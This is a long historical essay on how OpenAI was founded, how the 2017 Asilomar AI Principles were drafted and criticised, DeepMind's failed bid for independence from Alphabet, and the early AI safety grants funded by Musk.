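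But OpenAI was also racing to build AGI, which not every research competitor does. It invested heavily in large language models, showed that they worked, and released them to the public. After it released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google rushed to produce its own chatbot. Disputes within OpenAI also led to new companies. Amodei thought the lab was becoming too commercial, tried with others to have Altman removed, and left to found Anthropic in 2021 with about 15 colleagues. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Both had attended the dinner in Menlo Park, so three of today's leading AI companies trace back to it.

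It seems very likely that others would have discovered language models without OpenAI, but rather less likely that they would have done so as early. Even a delay would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument, because he thinks the research on control needed as much time as possible. Having more competitors also makes restraint harder, because a single leading lab can slow down whenever its own staff decide to, while a promise of restraint among four or five labs holds only if the least willing one keeps it.

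The founders' defence starts from Altman's first premise, that nobody can stop AI. The only choice left is then who builds it, and in 2015 that was Google, whose co-founder had reportedly told Musk that the best intelligence should win. A second lab with safety in its founding documents and no shareholders looked like an improvement. The defence is strongest for people who mainly fear that a company or a dictator will use AI to dominate everyone else, since a rival lab does make that harder. It is weak for people who mainly fear losing control of AI itself, because having a rival doesn't help either lab control its system and may leave both with less time to learn how. Musk had both fears and seems never to have asked which of them OpenAI would reduce.

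OpenAI was also a weaker counterweight than its founders had planned. They expected it to benefit the public because it had no financial obligations, but it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, a little over three years after its launch.

Some safety advocates have defended the company on other grounds. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk of catastrophe, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible, which let the public argue about AI in concrete terms. The argument has some merit, since few politicians had any reason to think about AI risk before ChatGPT. But the same release set off the scramble at Google, and nobody has a good way to weigh an informed public against a faster race.

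Hardly anyone in AI safety debated these issues openly while OpenAI was young. Alexander published an objection within a week of the launch, warning that open publication would give dangerous systems to careless and careful people alike. *What just happened?*, a later post by a member of the AI safety community, lists that essay as one of the very few discussions of the subject before ChatGPT. By then safety advocates had new ties to protect. Christiano and other safety researchers had gone to work at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had given it $30 million in 2017. That member recalls voting down someone else's post on the subject for fear that the community would alienate OpenAI, and now feels horrified at having been so sycophantic.

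## How were the Asilomar Principles written, who signed them and what do they require?

By January 2017, several of the people who had met in San Juan were competing with each other. Musk and Hassabis nevertheless sat on a panel together that month at FLI's second conference, and both signed the conference's 23 principles.

### Beneficial AI 2017

The conference took place at the Asilomar Conference Grounds on the Californian coast, the site of the biologists' 1975 meeting. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the full programme. The event began on 3 January with a workshop for the researchers funded by Musk's donation, and the main conference ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January to lunch on Sunday. FLI again promised the speakers discretion, this time under what it called a "FrieNDA". It published talks only with the speakers' approval, but expected to be able to post nearly all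 of them.

As in Puerto Rico, the contentious subject, human-level AI, came between less contentious ones. Friday was mostly about jobs and the economy, with Google's Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman among the speakers. On Saturday morning Hassabis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Yann LeCun of Facebook spoke about how to build human-level AI. In the afternoon, Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Russell and five others discussed what would happen if somebody succeeded, and what they would like to happen. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, joined Legg and Soares on the next panel, about research that might make a good outcome more likely. Sunday was about law, policy and ethics, and Altman spoke on a panel about AI and the law with Google's general counsel. DeepMind's founders also had private business at the venue.

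The guests were more varied than in 2015. Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that he shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector.

### From a long list to 23 statements

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to find out whether the field shared a vision of AI and, if so, what it was. They began by reading reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiling a long list of opinions on how people should manage it. Others had already published guidelines, including the engineers' association IEEE, a Stanford study group and the White House. The organisers looked for opinions that overlapped and simplified them where they could to produce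 a first set of principles.

Before the conference, the organisers surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, then revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version. They added several principles, improved others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees how much they supported each version of each principle. They kept only the statements that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23.

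The group discussions went more smoothly at some tables than at others. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's table, explaining the moral idea behind each suggestion and leading everyone to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes at the exercise while others became very emotional, and his girlfriend reported that some tables "did everything short of come to blows". The groups had little time to settle such arguments. The programme set aside two hours after lunch for group sessions on each of the two full days, which would have allowed about ten minutes for each of the final 23 principles if the groups had discussed nothing else.

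Because each principle needed 90% support, a small minority could veto it. If all of the roughly 157 people whom Conn names as attendees had answered the final survey, 16 objectors could have blocked any principle. At least ten attendees worked for Google or DeepMind, so they could have blocked one with a handful of allies. Nothing suggests that they organised to do so, and they hardly needed to, because everyone drafting a principle knew it had to win 90% support.

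The rule also favours weak statements over strong ones. Suppose a hundred people vote on two versions of a principle. The strict version is "Nobody may release a powerful AI system until outside experts have tested it", and the mild version is "AI systems should be safe". Almost everyone who accepts the strict version will also accept the mild one, but many who accept the mild version will reject the strict one. The strict version might get 70 votes and the mild one 97, so only the mild one would go on the list, even though most of the group wanted the strict one.

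To win over the last few doubters, a drafter can add a qualification. Under Principle 6, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". A company that finds verification too hard can sign this comfortably. A drafter can also choose words that opponents can each read in their own favour. Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity instead of one state or organisation. Musk and Hassabis both signed the principles. Musk, who feared that Hassabis would come to dominate the world, could take Principle 23 as a rebuke to Hassabis. Hassabis presumably thought that DeepMind was working for everybody, and could take it as a description of his own company.

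The threshold still has some merit, because a bare majority would have shown much less about what the field was prepared to say in public. The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 did not contain the word "superintelligence". Two years later, at least 90% of a group that included several well-known sceptics supported a principle about who should benefit from superintelligence, and another about AI systems that improve themselves.

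### Who attended and who signed

FLI's list of attendees, mostly a photo caption, has 157 entries, including a question mark for an unidentified person. The list is not quite complete, since Hassabis appears in the programme but not in the caption. Two later critiques give much higher figures. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) puts attendance at almost 1,000, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts it at more than 1,000. Both figures probably come from confusing attendees with signers. FLI opened the principles for signature after the conference, and Bartosch and colleagues report that more than 1,000 AI researchers and almost 2,000 other people signed within six weeks.

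The number of signatories has since reached 5,720, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). A California Legislature resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), gives 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, which adds up to the same number. Either the list has not grown since 2023 or the institute has stopped updating the count.

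The lab leaders who signed include Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind, Altman, Musk and Sutskever of OpenAI, LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, and Jeff Dean, who ran Google Brain. Dean and Stephen Hawking, who also signed, are not listed as attendees. Amodei, Larry Page, Schmidt and Hoffman attended but do not appear in a 2018 copy of FLI's list of featured signers. That list included only a selection of several thousand signers, so any of the four may still have signed.

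People signed as individuals. Any commitment Hassabis made by signing was his own, and it put no obligation on DeepMind or its owner, Google. Companies could make joint statements when they wanted to, as they did through the Partnership on AI, an industry body founded in 2016 by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others. Its member organisations say they "believe in and endeavor to uphold" a list of *Tenets*. The first is to seek to ensure that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible", which is nearly word for word Principle 14. The tenets are no more precise than the principles, but a journalist can at least ask a member company what it has done about them, whereas Google can answer a question about Jeff Dean's signature by saying that it is his affair.

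At least eight Asilomar attendees have served on OpenAI's board: Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Hoffman, Shivon Zilis, Holden Karnofsky (who ran Open Philanthropy), the technology executive Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner were three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, also attended.

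Many of the people who later argued over how to govern OpenAI had thus spent a weekend at Asilomar discussing what AI developers ought to do. This does not mean that anybody recruited the board there. Altman and Musk had led it since OpenAI's launch, and Karnofsky joined in 2017 in connection with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also sponsored the conference, as did Musk and Tallinn. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that few people in 2017 had money, influence and an interest in AGI, and that FLI and OpenAI both drew on them.

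### What the text asks for

The principles come in three groups. The first five concern research, which should aim for beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence. It should be accompanied by funding for work on safety and social effects, contact with policymakers, a culture of trust among researchers, and efforts to avoid a race between developers. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, cover topics including safety, privacy, human control and autonomous weapons. The last five deal with longer-term issues, including catastrophic risks, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, June 2026) presents a different set of principles, from another conference at the same venue.

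Nineteen of the 23 principles use the word "should", and only three use "must". Principle 13 says that applying AI to personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty, which leaves much room for argument. The other two are Principle 21, on grave risks, and Principle 22, on self-improving systems. No lab had a self-improving system to control in 2017, so Principle 22, though firmly worded, required no change from its signers at the time.

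The text is also vague about who should do these things. Only two principles have AI developers as their subject. Principle 9 calls designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, with a responsibility to shape those implications. Only Principle 5 requires a particular kind of action from them. Most of the other principles describe a desirable state of affairs, such as broadly shared prosperity, but don't specify who should bring it about.

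A promise restrains people more if an outsider can answer four questions about it. Who must act? What must they do? How would anyone notice a breach? And what happens then? The three principles that matter most for the conduct of the labs give these answers:

| Question | Principle 5: race avoidance | Principle 18: arms race | Principle 22: recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Teams developing AI | Unstated; mainly governments, in practice | Unstated; presumably the developer |
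| What must they do? | "Actively cooperate", in some unspecified way | Avoid a race in lethal autonomous weapons, though not the weapons themselves | Apply "strict safety and control measures", which the text does not define |
| How would outsiders notice a breach? | From a leak, or a visibly rushed release | From military purchases, which would not show which signer was at fault | Probably not at all, unless an insider spoke out |
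| What happens then? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Principle 5 does best, but it is still hard to apply. It reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Suppose one lab plans six months of safety tests for a new system, then learns that a rival will release a similar one after only a month of testing, and cuts its own tests to two months. The first lab has cut a corner by its own standards. But the principle calls for cooperation, and the lab's director may have proposed a common testing period to the rival and been refused. The rival never intended to test for more than a month, so it has not cut anything. Read literally, the principle counts more against the more careful lab. Faulting the rival would require a common standard that both labs had fallen below, and the field had none in 2017.

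The attendees understood why cooperation would be hard. According to Alexander, some discussed the risk that close rivals would both skip safety tests, which called for regulation within a country and cooperation between countries, though Principle 5 does not mention regulation. The attendees, mostly Americans and Europeans, noticed that they had good contacts in some of their own governments but hardly any among Chinese or Russian AI researchers, and Alexander asked his readers for introductions.

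The philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended and signed, raised another obstacle in Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*. He doubted that there was any AI community for a code of conduct to bind. Doctors, lawyers and architects need training and a licence, which gives their professions a shared identity, and they can lose that licence if they misbehave. But anyone who can write code can work on AI, whether at Google or at home. Lin thought that a culture of cooperation had to come first and would be very hard to build.

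Under Principle 18, "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Arms races are between states, and no signer could avoid one alone. A signer could even sell such weapons to one government and argue that they would deter others from starting a race. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, one of the signers, said when the principles came out that militaries around the world were in this race "already, today". If he was right, the world was already in breach of the principle on the day FLI published it, and nobody could have identified which signer was responsible.

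Some signers read more into the sentence than it contains. Stefano Ermon of Stanford said that he did not want his own work to help anybody develop weapons. That is a personal promise, and other people could check whether he kept it. Bartosch and colleagues count a 2018 protest among the first effects of the principles. About 60 scientists from 30 countries called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research university, because it was working with the arms manufacturer Hanwha. Bartosch and colleagues offer no evidence of a connection, and researchers had been campaigning against such weapons since at least 2015. Still, a boycott is a real penalty, and it shows that the last row of the table depends on what other researchers are willing to do as well as on the text.

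Principle 22 applies to systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The word "designed" could let a company argue that a self-improving system is exempt. For example, a company might sell a programming assistant and also let its own engineers use it to build the next, better version. After a few rounds, the assistant might be doing most of the work, but the company could say that it designed a commercial product, that engineers still approve the changes, and that Principle 22 never applied. Gizmodo's 2017 report paraphrased the principle as a call to oversee any machine *capable* of recursive self-improvement. That wording would cover the assistant, but it is not the wording the signers endorsed. The signers also may not have shared an understanding of what they were regulating. One panel at the workshop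 that week debated whether self-improvement would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff".

The principles could have been worded more firmly. The bylaws Altman proposed for OpenAI in 2015 would have required the board's consent before any dangerous release. Someone would still have had to judge what counted as dangerous, but the bylaws specified who had to decide and when, and an employee who ignored the board would have been breaking a contract.

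### Platitudes, omissions and the guest list

Alexander thought most of the statements were "generic platitudes", and found it hilarious to watch a room full of geniuses debate them. He compared them to people in a sensory deprivation tank, who hallucinate because they have so little to perceive. He otherwise liked the conference very much.

Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, defended the vagueness. He told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways. He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools, instead of only making them better and faster. This is a fair defence of a document meant to start conversations, but it doesn't help anyone hold signers to the principles, because a developer who thinks about the consequences and goes ahead anyway has done all that Aguirre asked.

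Lin signed because FLI seemed to have consolidated the earlier lists, in what he called a "meta-analysis", instead of inventing another. He defended the principles as norms, which he argued can work without legal force. He told Gizmodo that the United States had not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but largely obeyed it anyway, because it feared the outcry if it did not. However, landmine use is easier to define and detect than a breach of the principles. The American example has also become weaker, since the United States loosened its own rules in 2020 and approved landmines for Ukraine in 2024. Lin told Conn that norms were much better than nothing, but that if they were the main line of defence "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

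Some signers had reservations. Under Principle 19, on capability caution, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus. The computer scientist Dan Weld said that as a scientist he agreed, because he was against unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and so distracted people from more likely problems such as mass unemployment or a terrorist using AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on computer security, took the opposite view. He said that cryptographers routinely assume the worst case, and that if AI researchers did the same and turned out to be wrong, they would still be in great shape.

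Yampolskiy's argument works if preparation takes little effort, but Weld objected that it uses up attention that other problems need. The principle does not settle this disagreement because it covers neither dates nor which problems people should worry about first. That is probably why both men could sign it. One can therefore infer little from a signature, even from someone who read the principle carefully and agreed with it.

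Bill Hibbard, who has written on the safety and ethics of AI, refused to sign. FLI had invited him to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar. His main objection, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), was that the principles did not require the developers of all advanced AI systems to tell the public what the systems were for and how they worked. Principles 7 and 8 ask for explanations only when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a court's decision. He argued that without broader transparency, people would have to trust a technological elite to resolve the many ambiguities in the other principles. Sharing the prosperity that AI creates, for instance, could mean subsistence payments for people who had lost their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of the machines. Principle 12 gives people the right to control their own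 data, but this is of limited use to somebody who cannot find out what a company's AI system does with that data.

One objection is that such openness would also teach criminals and dictators how to build dangerous AI. Hibbard replied that respectable companies hide things too, citing Volkswagen's use of secret software to cheat on emissions tests. He thought governments could detect secret AI projects because they would use a lot of computing power and electricity and need to gather data from the world. He also cited a remark by Andrew Ng of Baidu that data, not algorithms, protects a company from its competitors, so publishing algorithms would give away only a year or two of its lead.

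Hibbard underrated how much a year or two matters in a race. His worry about unaccountable companies was sound, though. Principle 4 calls for a culture of transparency among researchers and developers but doesn't mention the public, and two of the signers, Sutskever and Musk, already regarded OpenAI's openness as temporary. A principle like Hibbard's would have had great difficulty reaching 90% agreement. He believed that he or his allies could have argued for one if FLI had invited them.

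Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, praised the signers for recognising the threat from AI but thought the principles far too weak to contain it. The federation, which grew out of protests against nuclear weapons in the 1950s, argued that nuclear powers could not rely on trust and so needed ways to check on each other. The principles seem to be based on the assumption that researchers can cooperate freely if they want to, although companies and armies set much of the research agenda. The federation also pointed out that the principles contain many undefined terms and no rule on who has the right to define them.

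It called on governments to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a grave danger before anyone can calculate its likelihood. It also called for measures, in place before anyone builds an AI system with general abilities, to stop the system endangering people "at any time, under any circumstances". No engineer can guarantee that about any machine, so the demand comes close to a ban. Principle 21 instead requires efforts to reduce a risk to be "commensurate" with its expected impact, which usually means the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

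Lin found that word unclear. He imagined a danger that had a 0.000001% chance, or one in a hundred million, of killing everyone in the world. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths is 75, which would justify a modest effort. Counting all the people who might live in later centuries can make the expected loss large enough to outweigh nearly every other problem. Two signers could therefore do this calculation honestly and disagree about whether a lab should spend almost none of its budget on safety or most of it. In a 2023 open letter complaining that AI developers were not planning carefully enough, FLI quoted the neighbouring Principle 20, which calls for "commensurate care and resources" but does not specify how much is enough.

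Blue and Hogan, two Canadian scholars, objected that FLI had gathered a privileged group behind closed doors to decide what AI should be for, and that the public and its regulators could only react to the result. In their view, this gave the industry control over its own rules. They also thought the process promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

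Some of Blue and Hogan's evidence is wrong. They list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology companies, among those conspicuously absent, but she is in the group photograph. Her fellow critic Kate Crawford spoke on the same panel as Altman, and the heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of the arms division of Human Rights Watch were on another. Only five of the 23 principles are about the longer term. Blue and Hogan's criticism of the text itself is more convincing. None of the principles mentions discrimination, although researchers had already documented it in software used by courts and employers. Principle 12 protects the data people generate but does not mention the data others collect about them.

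The critics are also right that the meeting was closed to the public. FLI chose the guests, and three of the seven organising committee members worked for Google, Microsoft or IBM. Musk, one of the sponsors, was funding OpenAI at the time. FLI has never apologised for inviting only experts. On a later page, also called *Asilomar AI Principles*, it wrote that such meetings can "significantly improve common understanding and improve our collective future". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of one of FLI's partners, said in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* that he looked forward to more partners from around the world joining the conversation.

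The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited the public to comment after the attendees had voted on the principles. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to articles on particular principles and to long interviews with people such as Weld and Lin. FLI asks readers there to keep disagreements polite.

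## What did DeepMind's founders seek in private at Asilomar?

DeepMind's founders went to Asilomar in January 2017 hoping to win partial independence from Google. They had been working since 2015 on a plan they called Project Mario, which Sebastian Mallaby describes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Several people who could help or stop them attended the conference, including Reid Hoffman, who had money to offer; Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer; and Larry Page, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

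Mallaby told Ahmed (2026), who interviewed him for Fortune, that he had talked to Hassabis for more than 30 hours and to 100 people around Hassabis. He was "very confident" that Hassabis's values were good. His book is therefore a strong source on what the founders wanted, but probably more sympathetic to them than a Google executive's account would be. Conn's attendance list confirms that Hoffman, Walker and Page were all at Asilomar, and press reports from 2021 confirm that the negotiation took place and how it ended. The private conversations are much harder to verify.

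### A board of nine

The founders had already tried one form of outside oversight, the safety board that met once at SpaceX in August 2015. Earlier that month, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Businesses with little connection to search or advertising would have their own chief executives, which gave DeepMind a precedent for asking to run itself.

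Under Project Mario, DeepMind would have stayed inside Alphabet but answered to a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both companies. A majority would have required five votes, so neither company could have won a disputed vote without at least two of the outsiders. If Alphabet had wanted to sell a DeepMind system to an army and DeepMind's three members had objected, Alphabet would have had to persuade two outsiders to support the sale. If all three outsiders had sided with DeepMind, Alphabet would have lost by six votes to three, even though it had paid for the technology.

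Such a board is independent only if the owner cannot replace its members at will. DeepMind was a British company, and under British law a simple majority of shareholders can dismiss a director, regardless of the director's contract. Alphabet owned all of DeepMind, so unless it gave up some of its rights as owner, it could have lost a board vote and then replaced the directors.

This is presumably why DeepMind's managers also asked for deeper legal changes. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can dismiss its directors just by buying it.

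The plan does not fit well with Musk's belief that Hassabis wanted to rule the world through AI, since a would-be dictator has little reason to give outsiders the deciding votes. But Hassabis would have gained power too. Alphabet could overrule any decision he made as head of a subsidiary, whereas on the new board he and his two colleagues would have needed only two more votes. Project Mario would have turned something like Principle 23, on superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, into a voting rule, a much bigger concession from Alphabet than signing the principle.

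### The days at Asilomar

Hoffman promised $1 billion if DeepMind left Google. He could afford it because Microsoft had completed its cash purchase of LinkedIn a month earlier. The offer was surprising, since he had helped to fund OpenAI at its launch little more than a year before, which Hassabis saw as a betrayal. At least one of the relationships strained in 2015 had evidently recovered, perhaps because Hoffman remained on good terms with Suleyman.

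The money was for leaving Google, while Project Mario would have kept DeepMind inside Alphabet and presumably on its payroll. The offer mainly helped the founders bargain, because they could now threaten to leave.

Leaving Alphabet would have been difficult. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million, and at that rate Hoffman's billion would have lasted less than two years. Alphabet would have kept the company's software and patents. The founders would have had to persuade their staff to resign and then replace Google's data centres.

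Suleyman introduced Walker to Angela Kane, a German diplomat who had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs until 2015. He may have wanted to show Walker the kind of person who could fill one of the outside seats, since a lawyer might accept an experienced diplomat more easily than three unknown critics.

Kane also had no AI company of her own, which mattered after what Musk and Hoffman had done. Outside members are hard to choose for any board of this kind, because the people who know most about AI often have a stake in it, and those without a stake must rely on the company to explain what they are voting on.

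Hassabis himself talked to Page, his most valuable potential ally. Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, held a majority of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, so Page could probably have pushed the plan through if he had wanted it enough.

Hassabis then left the conference early to see Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on Monday 9 January. He missed little, as his last panel was on Saturday afternoon. The trip suggests that Page's goodwill had not settled the matter. Page had put Pichai in charge of Google in 2015, and Google's products stood to lose an in-house AI laboratory.

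### How the negotiation ended

The talks dragged on for another four years, and Suleyman dropped out before they ended. Fortune (2019) reported in August that he was on leave after controversy over some of the projects he led. A DeepMind spokeswoman said he was taking time out after "10 hectic years" and gave no reason. That December he announced he was moving to a policy job at Google.

Page stepped down in the same month, and Pichai, the executive with the strongest commercial reason to refuse the plan, became head of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, as well as Google. The plan had now lost one of its main advocates and its most powerful potential supporter.

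Alphabet called off the negotiations in late April 2021, according to Singh, and the news became public on 21 May. DeepMind remained a separate laboratory until April 2023, when Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Some accounts date the end of DeepMind's struggle for autonomy to this merger, although the talks about its legal status had ended two years earlier.

Instead of the board they wanted, DeepMind's managers got an ethics board that would review the laboratory's work. Most of its members were Google executives, so Google could not lose a vote if they all agreed, whereas Alphabet could have under Project Mario.

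Hassabis had failed to get a formal check on what Google did with DeepMind, but the 2023 merger with Google's other AI laboratory gave him more authority of a different kind. He became head of the combined group, Google DeepMind, and so took charge of most of Google's advanced AI research.

### Why access was not enough

At Asilomar, the founders could speak to Alphabet's chief executive, Google's chief lawyer, a possible board member and a willing funder in a single weekend, with no reporters present. This was unusual access, but Alphabet still owned DeepMind and Google still wanted its research.

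Google's commercial interest was especially strong at that moment. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind*, their 2023 announcement of the merger, that Google had been an "AI-first company" since 2016 and had used AI to improve Search, YouTube and Gmail. If Pichai had accepted Project Mario in January 2017, he would have let three outsiders help decide what Google could do with its best-known AI laboratory within about a year of making AI the centre of its strategy, while Alphabet kept paying for the work. He had reason to refuse even if he cared about safety.

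Distrust doesn't explain the refusal very well either. Pichai trusted Hassabis enough to put him in charge of the merged laboratory, but that did not require Google to give up any control, since Hassabis worked for him. The dispute over Project Mario was about who would have the final say. Talking in person can clear up misunderstandings, and a friend may get a hearing that a stranger would not, but Pichai could understand Hassabis perfectly and still want to keep the final say.

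The founders' best threat was to leave. A similar threat worked at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and owned the computers they would need. The directors had the legal power to keep him out, but he was back within five days. Hoffman could offer DeepMind's founders money but no data centres, and they never carried out their threat.

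Hoffman's friendship with Suleyman, which had formed partly through concern about AI, eventually led to another competitor in the field, as the Menlo Park dinner had. After Suleyman left Google, *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman* greeted him as the newest member of Greylock, the venture capital firm where Hoffman was a partner. In 2022 the two men helped found Inflection AI, which built a chatbot. Two years later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff.

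### What remained inside Google

There is some evidence that the years of argument left Google with lasting safety institutions, even though the founders lost the main dispute. In October 2017, nine months after Asilomar, DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society, with Bostrom as an adviser. The unit's two leaders, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, had both attended the conference. However, the unit studied the effects of AI and had no power to stop a product, and only the timing and the conference guest list connect it with the talks. The 2021 review board is more clearly connected, since DeepMind got it when the talks failed, but Google still made the decisions.

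Hassabis's personal influence probably mattered more. People who have worked with him say he often put higher-minded pursuits ahead of making money for Google, which suggests he had considerable freedom. After the merger, he could use his position to shape what Google built without having to win a board vote, but only as long as he kept the job.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would oversee the Gemini models and frontier research and report to Pichai. Hassabis would continue to advise them both.

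Hassabis wrote that the decision was his own. He felt that AGI was close and wanted time to influence what came next. But *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One of them said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to the company's Californian headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Even if that is true, Google can end that autonomy whenever it chooses.

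Some of what the founders feared has also happened. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a blog post critical of the deal, says Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen, and calls the story "a cautionary tale". The nine-member board might also have approved the contract, but Alphabet's representatives would have had to persuade at least two people who did not work for them.

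The post also discusses Hassabis's newer proposal, a standards body within the US government for companies that build the most advanced AI models. He compares it to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The new body would again give people outside Google some control over its AI, but Google could not dismiss them, and they would also supervise its competitors. Project Mario would have restricted only Alphabet, which was one of the better reasons for refusing it.

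## Did the meetings make safety research respectable?

The meetings probably helped make safety research respectable, and they led to the first sizeable fund for academics who wanted to do it. People only had to stop sneering at the research, or stop expecting others to sneer. That was a much smaller change than giving up control of DeepMind, which Hassabis could not persuade Google to do because it stood to lose by it. It is much less certain that the meetings changed what most AI researchers think.

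### The postdoc and the professor

According to Slate Star Codex, one of the best-received talks at Asilomar was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. It included a story about a postdoc who hid his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor had also been studying it in secret.

The postdoc and his professor both already took safety research seriously, but the postdoc took his professor's silence for disapproval, and the professor made the same assumption about everyone else. If both had been at Asilomar when well-known researchers applauded a call to break the taboo, each would have seen the other clapping, and neither could easily have dismissed the subject as cranky afterwards. A meeting can end a taboo this way by creating common knowledge, without changing anyone's mind.

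The same process can make people believe in an agreement that doesn't exist. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a hall think safety research is valuable, and the other 60 think it is harmless but pointless. If they all clap out of politeness, everyone goes home believing that nearly everyone is in favour, and the 60 now keep quiet about their doubts. Scott Alexander suspected something like this in his Slate Star Codex account, where he wrote that the conference had done a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued the research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

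Polite support for safety research is nearly as useful as sincere support to a postdoc choosing a topic, as long as the people who hire postdocs and review their papers stay polite, but it is much less useful when a company has to delay a product.

The story is weak evidence, since Alexander was repeating an anecdote about two people he did not name. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the Puerto Rico meeting, gave better evidence in 2016, when it wrote that the meeting had caught the attention of prominent people new to the subject and that many of them seemed to take the subject more seriously as a result. Open Philanthropy was explaining why it was giving FLI another $100,000, so it had some reason to describe the meeting favourably, but it also openly criticised FLI's other plans on the same page.

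### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his gift on 15 January 2015, four days after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and adding that he agreed with them. His remark implies that the signatures led to the gift, but he had been worried about AI since 2012, so the letter may have given him an occasion to donate more than it convinced him.

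FLI began taking applications on 22 January, as Galef announced. It offered project grants to individuals and small teams, and centre grants to new institutes for policy and forecasting. It planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money in this first round. Nearly 300 teams applied, or over 300 according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same number of winners, perhaps because some teams received less than the reviewers had recommended.

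Open Philanthropy contributed another $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded. The contribution also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which FLI had to spend evenly over three years at $2 million a year. If FLI had used some of the gift for a one-year project, it would have had trouble spending that project's share in the second and third years. Without Open Philanthropy's money, about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded.

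Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped read the first-round applications and joined the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. In a review written 18 months into the projects, Open Philanthropy thought the work might also have benefited Amodei's engagement with AI safety, though it was not confident of this. He went on to run Anthropic, so even a small effect on him could have mattered more than most of the grants.

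The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy run by Oxford and Cambridge. That left an average of about $150,000 for each of the other 36 projects. Many of these ran for three years on around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. Although Alexander heard people at Asilomar talk about their "lucrative grants", most of the grants were too small to be very lucrative.

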